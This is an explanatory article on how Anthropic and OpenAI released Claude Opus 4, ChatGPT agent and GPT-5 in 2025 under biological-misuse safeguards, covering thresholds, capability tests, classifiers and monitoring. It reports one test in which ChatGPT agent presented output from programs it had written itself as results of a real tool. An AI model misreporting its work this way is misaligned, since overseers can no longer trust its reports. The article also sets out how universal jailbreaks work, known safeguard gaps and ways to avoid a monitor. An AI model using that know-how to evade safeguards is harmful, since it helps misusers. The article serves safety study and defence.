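# The first frontier AI models released under heightened biological-misuse safeguards, 2025

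## The 2025 releases and the threat their safeguards were built for

Between May and August 2025, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI released the first frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day) under heightened safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and then GPT-5. Each company had tested its models before launch and could not rule out that they might help a novice make a biological weapon, though neither had shown that they would. Both companies therefore based their case for release on protections around the models, such as filtering answers, monitoring conversations and banning accounts.

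Claude Opus 4 came first. Anthropic released it on 22 May and announced its new protections the same day, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. It was the stronger of the two Claude 4 models. Anthropic judged that the weaker one, Claude Sonnet 4, had not come near the level of concern, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which explains the decision.

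ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, followed on 17 July. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI published with it, describes it as combining two earlier products: deep research, which works through many sources and writes a report, and Operator, which carries out tasks in a remote browser. It could also run code and read a user's files. It was the first product that OpenAI classed as "High" for biological risk, according to Nolan's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...* (2025).

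GPT-5 came out on 7 August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picks between them. OpenAI gave the High classification to the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking.

OpenAI had given notice in a post of 18 June, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), which described the safeguards it was adding as its models improved. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of the reasoning model o3 to reach the High level. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted him on how well the protections must work: "We basically need, like, near perfection."

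All three are hosted models, which people can use only through the developer's servers or a partner's. Users never hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so the developer can filter requests and answers, monitor use, and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run them and train them further, and a filter on the developer's servers doesn't apply to those copies. Anthropic conceded in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that its safeguards might be unable to pass its own attack tests if it released the weights, because further training would probably remove the safeguards easily.

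### The two policies and their thresholds

Both companies made these decisions under policies they wrote themselves. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and the version that governed Claude Opus 4 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch. The policy pairs capability thresholds, which are levels of ability fixed in advance, with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 is the baseline. ASL-3 adds a deployment standard to guard against misuse by the model's users and a security standard to guard against theft of the model's weights. The security standard covers criminals, terrorist groups and most other attackers, but not states that specifically target the company.

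The threshold at issue, CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), is a model's ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic gave an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as its example of a basic background, so the "novice" in this debate has somewhat more training than a layperson.

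Anthropic must show that a model is far enough below the threshold or treat it as having crossed it. The company still thought it could show this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model before the Claude 4 generation. It then decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3 whether or not tests had proved this necessary, partly to have the protections ready and partly to start learning from their use. With Opus 4, it found that it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3. It announced at the same time that it might remove the protections if further testing put the model below the threshold.

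OpenAI's counterpart is its *Preparedness Framework* (version dated 15 April 2025). Under it, OpenAI may not deploy a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In biology and chemistry, a model has High capability if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, meaning help beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

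OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent met this definition. But its earlier models had already been close to meeting it, and the company reasoned that a series of small gains could together be enough for a model to do so. OpenAI repeated the precautionary wording for GPT-5 three weeks later.

The two thresholds are similar, but Anthropic's covers deploying a weapon as well as making one, while OpenAI's mentions only making one. They also use different baselines. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) counts only harm beyond what attackers could do with the tools of 2023, while OpenAI's reference point is 2021. Both companies concentrated on biology within their wider categories. Anthropic's new filters at first covered only biological weapons, and OpenAI put biological tests ahead of chemical ones because biological harm could be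 more severe.

Neither threshold contains a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that the High definition leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" raises the same question. So when a company reported that it could not rule out that a model had crossed its threshold, the uncertainty came partly from the tests and partly from the threshold's vague definition.

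Both policies remain in use, though Anthropic rewrote its RSP in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the early versions tied each capability level to required mitigations and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put them in place. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the old CBRN-3 threshold under the name "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production", without the radiological and nuclear parts, and commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections for models that reach it. In August 2026, OpenAI was still reasoning as it had in 2025, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model's hacking abilities would reach a still higher level, Critical.

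### A different argument for release

Before May 2025, Anthropic ran all its models under ASL-2. That meant training them to refuse dangerous requests, detecting some misuse automatically, enforcing a usage policy, and paying outsiders who reported serious weaknesses. OpenAI also trained its models to refuse requests that broke its rules. Users got around such training with jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. The worst kind is the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a forbidden domain. Anthropic acknowledged that when it first committed to the ASL-3 standard, universal jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use".

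This weakness was tolerable because the argument for release rested on the models' limited abilities rather than their refusals. Developers measure those abilities by testing a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, which shows what a misuser could get if every safeguard failed. They look for uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with other resources such as internet search. If even the helpful-only version gives a novice no meaningful uplift toward a weapon, jailbreaking the released model won't provide any either. OpenAI described this reasoning in April 2025, saying that its models' "own limitations" had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, and that its tests had shown no capacity for severe harm even with the safeguards off. It added that it was on the cusp of systems for which this argument would no longer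 be enough.

The case for releasing the three 2025 models depends on attackers being unable to get serious uplift from them, even though the helpful-only versions might provide it. This is harder to establish than a lack of dangerous capability. A developer can largely finish testing capability before launch, although better prompting or further training may later draw out more than the testers found. Whether safeguards hold depends on the ingenuity of everyone who will ever attack them, so a claim that they work can be true at release and false a month later.

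Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from this second argument. A classifier guard is a separate model that reads inputs and outputs in real time and blocks forbidden content. Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, in this case jailbreaks. Remediation means changing the safeguards so that a known jailbreak stops working. Some legitimate scientists need answers that the guards would block, so both companies also planned exemptions that let vetted users use the model with some safeguards lifted. OpenAI calls its programme trusted access.

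Anthropic had outlined most of this in October 2024, in non-binding plans that are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). In its report on the activation, the company wrote that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect" and that it expected to keep fixing it.

### The attack the safeguards are meant to stop

No developer can guard equally against everything, so the safeguards are based on a threat model, an account of who might attack, by what route, and where an AI model would help. Both companies developed their threat models with outside specialists, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Anthropic withheld the details for fear of encouraging attempts, but disclosed its advisers' general view that making a biological weapon takes a great deal of knowledge and skill, often fails, and usually has at least one step at which people get stuck. Boaz Barak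 of OpenAI, whom Nolan quoted, explained the focus on biology by saying that materials are less of an obstacle there than for nuclear weapons, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill, and a language model can provide knowledge.

One good answer will not get a novice through work that is long and keeps going wrong. Anthropic expected a non-expert to need "substantial and persistent guidance", with dozens of queries over weeks if not months. OpenAI reached a similar estimate by a different method. It mapped the stages an attacker would have to pass through and marked as critical the steps where failure would badly delay or deter the attempt and where AI could play a central part. It concluded that an attacker would have to probe the model persistently over weeks or months. The agreement between the two companies is some evidence for the estimate, but weaker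 evidence than it would be if SecureBio had not advised both. Both estimates also concern an event nobody has observed, and Anthropic described AI help toward such weapons as "not yet empirically established".

Most of the design follows from that estimate. A single leaked fact matters little, particularly if it is already in print, and Anthropic said that its ASL-3 measures do not aim to prevent the extraction of such facts or to defend against jailbreaks that are not universal. If a jailbreak works on only one question, a novice has to find another for the next question, dozens of times over. A jailbreak that works on every question but makes the model's answers less reliable is not much more useful, because a novice is poorly equipped to notice the errors. Experts who tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent for OpenAI found that its mistakes could set back even semi-experienced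 people by months. The main threat is therefore what Anthropic calls a "highly effective universal jailbreak", which opens most of a forbidden domain and leaves the answers detailed and correct. The more of the domain a jailbreak opens, and the more detailed and correct the answers remain, the more uplift it gives.

A universal jailbreak is more dangerous once it is published. Finding one takes skill in manipulating AI models, which a would-be attacker with a biology degree may well lack, but anyone can copy one from a forum. Anthropic therefore ranked a public universal jailbreak as its most important threat. It thought it unlikely that an attacker would find one unaided, obtain one privately, abuse an exemption or steal the weights. In the change log of the 2026 policy, the company explains that the danger behind CBRN-3 is large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, which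 is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft of the weights.

OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, but the specialists the company consulted also worried about models directly helping experts create, modify and deploy known biological threats, and OpenAI took measures against this before it launched ChatGPT agent. The reasoning about dozens of queries fits experts less well, though OpenAI's estimate of weeks or months of probing includes no exception for them. An expert stuck at one step might need only a few good answers, and a safeguard that reliably breaks up long projects could miss them.

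Anthropic said it was unsure how likely it was that a non-expert could get a workable plan from a model in a short session and then carry it out over months without further help. It thought that someone with months to spend would gain far more from continuing advice, so it "provisionally excluded" short interactions from its main analysis, though it expected the safeguards to reduce that risk too. OpenAI said its analysis was sensitive to assumptions about attackers' effort and the kinds of uplift AI might provide, and that it would revisit those assumptions as conditions changed, but it did not specifically discuss short sessions.

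In OpenAI's system card, two virologists from SecureBio who had spent about ten hours with ChatGPT agent reported that they could stack tasks more effectively than with earlier models and get background, experimental design and protocols from a single interaction. If one request can replace many, the number of queries becomes a less reliable measure of danger, and a jailbreak that works only briefly becomes more useful to whoever has it.

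## Capability tests behind the decisions

Neither company could have people try to make a biological weapon with its model's help, so both used proxies, which are safe tasks that require some of the same knowledge or skill. Some proxies are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Others are longer tasks that a model works through with software tools, or sessions in which biosecurity specialists question it for hours or days. Both companies used helpful-only versions of their models for much of this testing.

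### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic's system card for the two Claude 4 models divides the company's tests into two kinds. A rule-out test can show that a model is too weak to worry about if the model scores below a set mark. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold takes a rule-in test, which requires a higher mark, consistent performance and usually a trial with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

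"Could not rule out" was enough to trigger ASL-3 because the RSP requires Anthropic to add protections when it lacks evidence that a model is safe. A high score on a rule-out test removes that evidence, though it does not prove that the model is dangerous. Rule-in evidence would have taken longer to collect. Anthropic noted in its report on the activation that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model nears the threshold, and it launched Opus 4 while still studying whether the model needed ASL-3.

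Opus 4 scored clearly higher than Sonnet 4 on two long virology tasks, which Anthropic developed with SecureBio and the consultancies Deloitte and Signature Science. The model had to plan how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish, designing the workflow and writing the laboratory protocols. A score below 0.5 would rule out the ASL-3 threshold, a score above 0.8 would rule it in, and a score in between would call for more evidence. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task and 0.72 on the second, while Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635.

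Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on one of the two tasks, but Sonnet 4 did not fall below the rule-out mark on either. Anthropic correctly described Sonnet 4 as below the rule-in mark, but the case for leaving it at ASL-2 had to rest on other tests. The scores on both tasks were also based on the best of five attempts, which overstates the help a novice would get, because a novice could not tell which attempt was the good one. Anthropic made the same point about a different test, where it preferred the average score.

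Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 over three days. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon. They rated Sonnet 4 about level with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, with some improvements but not enough, in their view, to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. The exercise had no pass mark, and Anthropic relied on the experts' judgment of whether releasing the model without ASL-3 would meaningfully raise the risk. Anthropic reported that some of its outside testers found Opus 4 "qualitatively different" in performance from any model they had tested before. In a small planning trial with human participants, Opus 4 gave more help than Sonnet 4 and came close to Anthropic's limit.

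Other results were less alarming. On 33 questions about biological weapons written by Deloitte staff, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat human experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well below the threshold of 27. Anthropic considered these scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. On LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of laboratory biology, Opus 4 reached human level on three of the four parts that Anthropic used but fell well short of it on reading figures. No model completed a task that combined designing DNA with getting the order past suppliers' safety screening.

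The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's test of laboratory troubleshooting, could no longer distinguish between the models. In its hardest version, a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Expert virologists average 22.1%. Opus 4 beat that score, but so did Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2. Anthropic called the test saturated, meaning that models already scored too high for it to be informative.

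The case for ASL-3 therefore rested mainly on the virology tasks, the expert sessions and the planning trial. These resemble an attacker's work more closely than a quiz does, and Opus 4 outperformed Sonnet 4 on all of them.

Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes, and in this case it could rule out the danger. A bioengineering expert who spent two days with helpful-only versions found the model about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 and unlikely to help experts to a worrying degree. The model scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tasks.

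### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's benchmark results were less definite. One benchmark has 108 questions adapted from the protocol questions in LAB-Bench. Each introduces a serious error into a common published protocol, describes the failed result and asks for a fix. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience set the human baseline, with a median score of 42% and a consensus score of 54%. ChatGPT agent scored higher than the other models OpenAI tested, but below both human scores.

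The models did better on a test of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working in a field and rarely write down. OpenAI wrote the test with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, choosing questions that would be obscure to anyone who had not tried the procedure or did not know people in the field. Every model scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for PhD experts, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. The format probably explains part of the difference between the two tests. The tacit-knowledge test was multiple choice, while the protocol test required a written answer, which OpenAI considered harder and more realistic.

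On an easier version of the VCT, with one correct answer per question, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier ones. Even GPT-4o, a much older model, scored above the human average of 40%.

SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent had improved mainly at searching the scientific literature. Eight of its staff tested a helpful-only version and judged it roughly level with o3, except on tasks that benefit from finding and combining many sources. To check this, they chose ten questions from World-Class Biology, an extremely hard benchmark. Each answer depended on finding a particular paper or set of papers. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. With so few questions, a model with a 15% chance on each would get four or more right about one time in twenty. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually missed, which partly explains o3's low score. The agent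 still failed the hard VCT questions that o3 failed, which fits the view that it had become better at finding information without becoming much better at virology.

The agent was also unreliable at carrying out tasks. In one test, it could not install a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the real tool's results.

OpenAI then invited seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It answered questions nearly as well as a subject expert, but did worse on tasks that required action, partly because of technical faults. The specialists thought it could cut days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students and researchers moving in from another discipline. A less experienced user, such as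 an undergraduate who knew some biology, would still need laboratory skill and critical judgment. They thought the real threat was a resourceful and persistent novice.

None of this showed that ChatGPT agent had crossed the High threshold, so the classification rested on OpenAI's argument about accumulated small gains.

### GPT-5

GPT-5 showed very little gain over earlier models in these tests. ChatGPT agent kept the highest score on the protocol questions, and o3 kept it on the tacit-knowledge test. OpenAI also introduced TroubleshootingBench, a benchmark that avoids published material. PhD scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, then wrote three questions about realistic mistakes in each. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its reference mark. The reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, scored highest of the models, one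 percentage point above o3.

SecureBio ran its own benchmarks ten times per model and also found no change in scores. The human experts in its comparison answered questions tailored to their specialities.

| SecureBio benchmark | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
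| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | No figure |

The helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and o3 also had similar scores on longer tasks. On a virology design task, GPT-5 scored 0.825 and o3 scored 0.830. On a task that involved programming a laboratory robot, GPT-5 scored 0.15, while o3 and the human baseline both scored 0.22.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 "remains on the cusp" of High capability, and that it applied the classification "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later, possibly more capable updates. This was a weaker claim than it had made for ChatGPT agent three weeks earlier.

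### What the tests could not measure

Saturation limits how well a benchmark can measure danger. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the companies' tests after the launch of Opus 4, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of...*, and pointed out that low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that does badly on these questions probably poses little extra risk, but one that does well may or may not, because passing a test is much simpler than carrying out a real project. Once models beat the experts on most benchmarks, a company that relies on rule-out tests will be unable to rule much out, whatever the real danger.

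Questions about tacit knowledge also test only the part that people can put into words. Epoch AI distinguishes this from somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill gained through laboratory practice, which multiple-choice tests and written planning exercises cannot measure. The tests also measure little about access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Sceptics regard physical skill and laboratory access as the main barriers to making a weapon. Epoch AI thought the sceptics might be overstating the importance of physical skill, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. Most of the specialists Anthropic surveyed thought tacit knowledge was important, but some thought its importance as a barrier was exaggerated. Anthropic had funded longer studies of the question.

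Web browsing creates another problem, contamination, in which a model finds the answer online and gets credit for reasoning it did not do. Contamination changed at least one result. OpenAI first reported that a helpful-only o3 with browsing scored 43% on the protocol questions, just above the median expert. After removing more contaminated answers, OpenAI lowered o3's score to below the experts'. For GPT-5, the company blocked a list of websites and reviewed suspicious runs by hand. Looking things up is still relevant to misuse, because a model that finds an obscure paper a novice would have missed has given real help. SecureBio's ten literature questions came closer to measuring that help than a test without browsing could.

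The tests may also have understated what the models could do. OpenAI described its results as a lower bound. Even the helpful-only versions did not always show a model at its best. A helpful-only gpt-5-thinking scored 42.9% on SecureBio's pathogen test, against 53.7% for a version with refusal training. On Anthropic's first virology task, the final models also outscored the helpful-only ones. ChatGPT agent seemed to change while SecureBio was testing it. It began giving quick answers instead of doing long searches, and its scores on two benchmarks fell below o3's.

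Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic keeps some of its thresholds and results secret, and Epoch AI complained that the companies also leave out details that would not help an attacker, such as the range of possible scores in Anthropic's planning trial. It added that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because a finding of danger brings extra work. In these three cases the companies chose the more burdensome classification, so this incentive is not an obvious reason to doubt them.

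### Too early or too late

The tests left the danger plausible but unproven, which is sufficient grounds for acting under a precautionary policy. Epoch AI thought Anthropic was largely justified, though it concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. Other results could also support the view that the companies acted too early. Opus 4 made errors that would have caused many attackers to fail. ChatGPT agent did worse than the median PhD scientist at fixing protocols, and the specialists who tried it expected it to most benefit people with laboratory experience, whereas OpenAI's threshold concerns novices.

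The opposite objection, that the safeguards came too late, is harder to answer, at least for OpenAI. It had released o3 in April 2025 without the High classification, and GPT-5 was no better than o3 on most of the tests. OpenAI described the models before ChatGPT agent as already on the cusp. If that justified heightened safeguards in August, it justified them in April too. Accumulated gains might explain the decision on ChatGPT agent, which was better at literature search, but not the one on GPT-5. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI's safeguards were ready by July but had not been ready for o3.

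This objection applies less to Anthropic, because Opus 4 improved on its predecessor in the tests that mattered most. But Sonnet 3.7, released under ASL-2, had already outscored the expert virologists, and Sonnet 4 was also released under ASL-2 with two virology scores in the undecided zone. Anthropic had also decided to apply the stronger safeguards to its next top model before test results could require them. At both companies, the timing of the change depended partly on preparation as well as on measured ability.

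### The threshold after 2025

Anthropic had kept open the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2, but instead it extended ASL-3 to later models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, says the company had since required ASL-3 for every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's. By then these models included Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic compared models on automated tests and saved its expensive human trials for those below the frontier, where the result might still justify ASL-2. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at ASL-2 after scoring 0.76 on the first virology task, not far below the 0.8 mark.

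Scores kept rising with Opus 4.6, which reached 0.912 on the second virology task and 48.3% on the VCT, and passed the human baseline on all four parts of LAB-Bench. Anthropic still reported "significant uncertainty" about the risk that Opus 4 and its successors posed. It did not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts still disagreed about tacit knowledge, and the tests remained proxies. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought ASL-3 was the right decision for that model but wrote that Anthropic's process for making such decisions was "breaking down".

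During 2026 Anthropic began calling its old threshold, for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and the next one, for novel weapons, CB-2. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and in its September system card it treated Claude Opus 5.5 the same way. Its reasoning was that Opus 5.5 is broadly as capable as earlier models it had "conservatively treated" as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds (Anthropic, 2026). By October it was applying CB-1 even to its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, based on automated tests alone.

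Treating the threshold as reached does not show that a model has reached it. Writing about Claude Mythos 5.1, also released in September, Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident that any model passes the threshold for known weapons. The reasoning for Opus 5.5 relies on a chain of comparisons with earlier models. Opus 4 was the first of these to get ASL-3, and Anthropic applied it because it could not determine whether the model had reached the threshold.

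The harder decisions now concern CB-2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a 2026 system card that also covers the less restricted Mythos 5, calls the finding that the model stays below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic relied on experts who found that the model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers after reading only their abstracts, and made mistakes that users outside the field did not notice. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the similar decision on that model, found that most of the decision depended on human-run tests of this kind. Without waiting for a model to cross CB-2, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards that also restrict biology research with both beneficial and harmful uses.

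## How the safeguards work and how the developers measured them

Anthropic and OpenAI both use several layers of protection, so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Some act while the user is waiting for an answer. Others act later, on stored conversations and accounts, to catch misuse that the first ones missed and keep it from happening again.

### A request to Claude Opus 4

When a user asks Claude Opus 4 a question about biology, an input classifier first scores the question for harm, and the system blocks it if the score is above a set threshold. Otherwise the question goes to Opus 4, which may refuse it because of its safety training. If Opus 4 starts to answer, an output classifier updates a separate harm score with each token (a word or part of a word). If that score crosses its own threshold, the system stops the answer mid-sentence.

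The classifiers are themselves language models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic makes them, starting with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. For Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses of the model into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and a middle group that could be legitimate but is also relevant to its threat model. The permitted uses matter as much as the prohibited ones, because a classifier trained only on prohibited examples tends to block the whole subject.

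Anthropic then generates thousands of training examples. In the method that Sharma and colleagues describe, a helpful-only model writes questions covering each category of the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A helpful-only model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic adds harmless conversations collected from contractors and trains the classifiers on the mixture. It can adapt the method to a different danger by rewriting the constitution and generating new data. In this way, it adapted the method, which it had first tried on a broader range of weapons and then on chemical ones, to guard Opus 4 against biological misuse.

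The output classifier has a harder job than the input classifier, because it must judge an answer that is not finished. Its training examples carry one label for the whole answer, but it has to produce a score at every token. By the end of training, it estimates the probability of harm at token *t* as the highest value it has reached so far:

p(t) = max over s ≤ t of σ(z(s))

Here z(s) is the raw score at token *s*, and σ converts that score to a probability between 0 and 1. Using the maximum matches practice because the system can't reverse a decision to stop an answer.

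A classifier's protection depends on the software around it and on which traffic passes through it. During an early test, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. From May 2025 to April 2026, the safeguards did not run on conversations from Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

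After a conversation, slower and more powerful classifiers review the stored traffic, within limits set by privacy and data-retention rules. This offline monitoring happens too late to stop an answer, but it can use more computation because no user is waiting for the result. Anthropic planned to use it to estimate how often attacks get past the real-time guards, to find new jailbreaks, and to count false positives, which are harmless content the guards wrongly block. The company also hired firms to search forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys, especially those of organisations with exemptions.

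When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it can retrain the classifiers using a method it calls jailbreak proliferation. A language model writes many variations on the reported attack, and the classifier trains on all of them so that it can also block similar attacks. Anthropic expected this to stop many jailbreaks but not all. An attack that exposed a basic flaw in the design might require a new kind of defence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still listed the same main layers for its ASL-3 models, including real-time guards, offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty.

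### A request to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI organised its safeguards around a taxonomy of biological content with three main categories, which OpenAI set out in the ChatGPT agent system card:

- **Biological weaponization** is help that has hardly any legitimate use, such as evading the checks that suppliers make on DNA orders.
- **High-risk dual-use biology** is help that would meaningfully advance someone's work on designing, altering, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent. It includes help with beneficial work, such as vaccine development.
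- **Low-risk dual-use biology** is general explanation that would not by itself enable anyone to do laboratory work.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse every request for weaponization help and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use subjects. It could still answer dual-use questions in general terms.

Two further models check the conversation. A fast topic classifier identifies whether the content concerns biology. If it does, the content goes to a reasoning monitor, a slower model that reasons before it answers. The monitor determines which category of the taxonomy a response belongs to, if any, and therefore whether the user may see it. These checks cover the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. Tool calls need checking because ChatGPT agent can search the web or run code long before it produces an answer.

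This arrangement had a small known gap. Users could see summaries of the agent's reasoning and a record of its actions while it worked, so forbidden information might briefly appear there even if the system later blocked the final answer. OpenAI thought such fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough to do much harm.

The last layer deals with people rather than messages. Automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, look for users who are trying to make a weapon. OpenAI bans them, tries to stop them from returning under other accounts, and may inform the police in extreme cases. OpenAI tested this layer by running two days of red-teaming traffic through it. Every active tester ended up in the high-risk review queue, and staff banned their accounts. The test showed that OpenAI could catch people who were attacking the system intensively, but not whether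 reviewers would notice someone who asked a few careful questions a week, as a patient attacker might.

OpenAI's safeguards first check whether a conversation is about biology, whereas Anthropic's classifiers look directly for harmful content. OpenAI's approach sends even a biology student's ordinary question to a second monitor that takes more compute, but an attacker who wants to avoid that monitor must hide that the conversation is about biology. Anthropic's classifiers cover what the company called a "narrow range" of harmful content. OpenAI's restrictions are broader by design and also withhold detailed help with some useful research. Its trusted-access programme would restore that help while still blocking weaponization.

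### What GPT-5 changed

OpenAI reused most of this system for GPT-5 but changed how it trained the model to handle dangerous questions. Earlier models learned either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether the request seemed acceptable. This works badly in biology, where the same question may come from a student or an attacker, and a general answer can be safe when a detailed one is not. It also rewards users who invent an innocent motive.

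The new method, safe completions, judges the answer rather than the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how training penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards helpfulness, whether the model answers directly or points the user to something safer. In comparisons with o3, GPT-5 gave safer answers to dual-use questions, and its remaining unsafe answers were less severe. Users should therefore gain less by inventing a motive, though the model must still recognise when an answer has become too detailed.

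GPT-5 was also the first High-capability model that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets developers build a model into their own products. OpenAI deals directly with each ChatGPT user, but through the API it may see only a developer's account, which could serve thousands of users. If one of them is an attacker, banning the developer would cut off all its users, while doing nothing would let the attacker continue.

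OpenAI added a field called safety_identifier, in which developers can give each of their users a separate label. If OpenAI sees repeated harmful biological requests from a developer's account, it recommends that the developer use the field and may withdraw access if the developer declines. With these labels, OpenAI can hold back answers to a flagged user until the monitor has checked them, interrupt an answer partway through, or reject all that user's future requests. It may also ask developers for identity or payment details. Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI does not keep the model's outputs. OpenAI still screens those outputs as the model produces them, but reviewers have less material to examine if they later suspect a long-running attempt at misuse.

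OpenAI has kept the same general approach for later models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published in July 2026, treats all three models in that family as High in biology and describes safeguards adapted to what each model can do.

### Protecting the weights

Someone who stole the weights would escape all these protections, so both companies also guard the weights. Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls for ASL-3. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also limited the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, this limit makes theft take longer and gives staff more time to notice it. The company called this control preliminary and hoped eventually to set the limit low enough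 to make it very difficult to steal the weights undetected.

OpenAI gave less detail but described a similar combination of restricted access, hardened systems, controls on outgoing data and monitoring. Anthropic reported outside audits and simulated break-ins. Both companies published success rates for their filters but not for their security, so the measurements below concern misuse by people using the hosted model.

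### How well Anthropic's classifiers performed

Anthropic ran automated tests on the classifiers for Opus 4 before release. A test item counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the model's answer.

Anthropic first checked whether the classifiers covered the right subject matter. They blocked 64.6% of the items in WMDP, a public set of questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons, and 72.3% of the items in the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic did not expect or want 100%. Both benchmarks omit the most hazardous questions to avoid spreading dangerous information, so many of the remaining ones are ordinary science, and a classifier that blocked them all would also block legitimate virologists.

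This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the two percentages hard to interpret. Anthropic did not say how many of the items its classifiers should have blocked, so 64.6% could be too low, too high or about right. In a third, more relevant result, the classifiers blocked every prompt or its answer from an internal trial in which people had planned an attack with a model's help.

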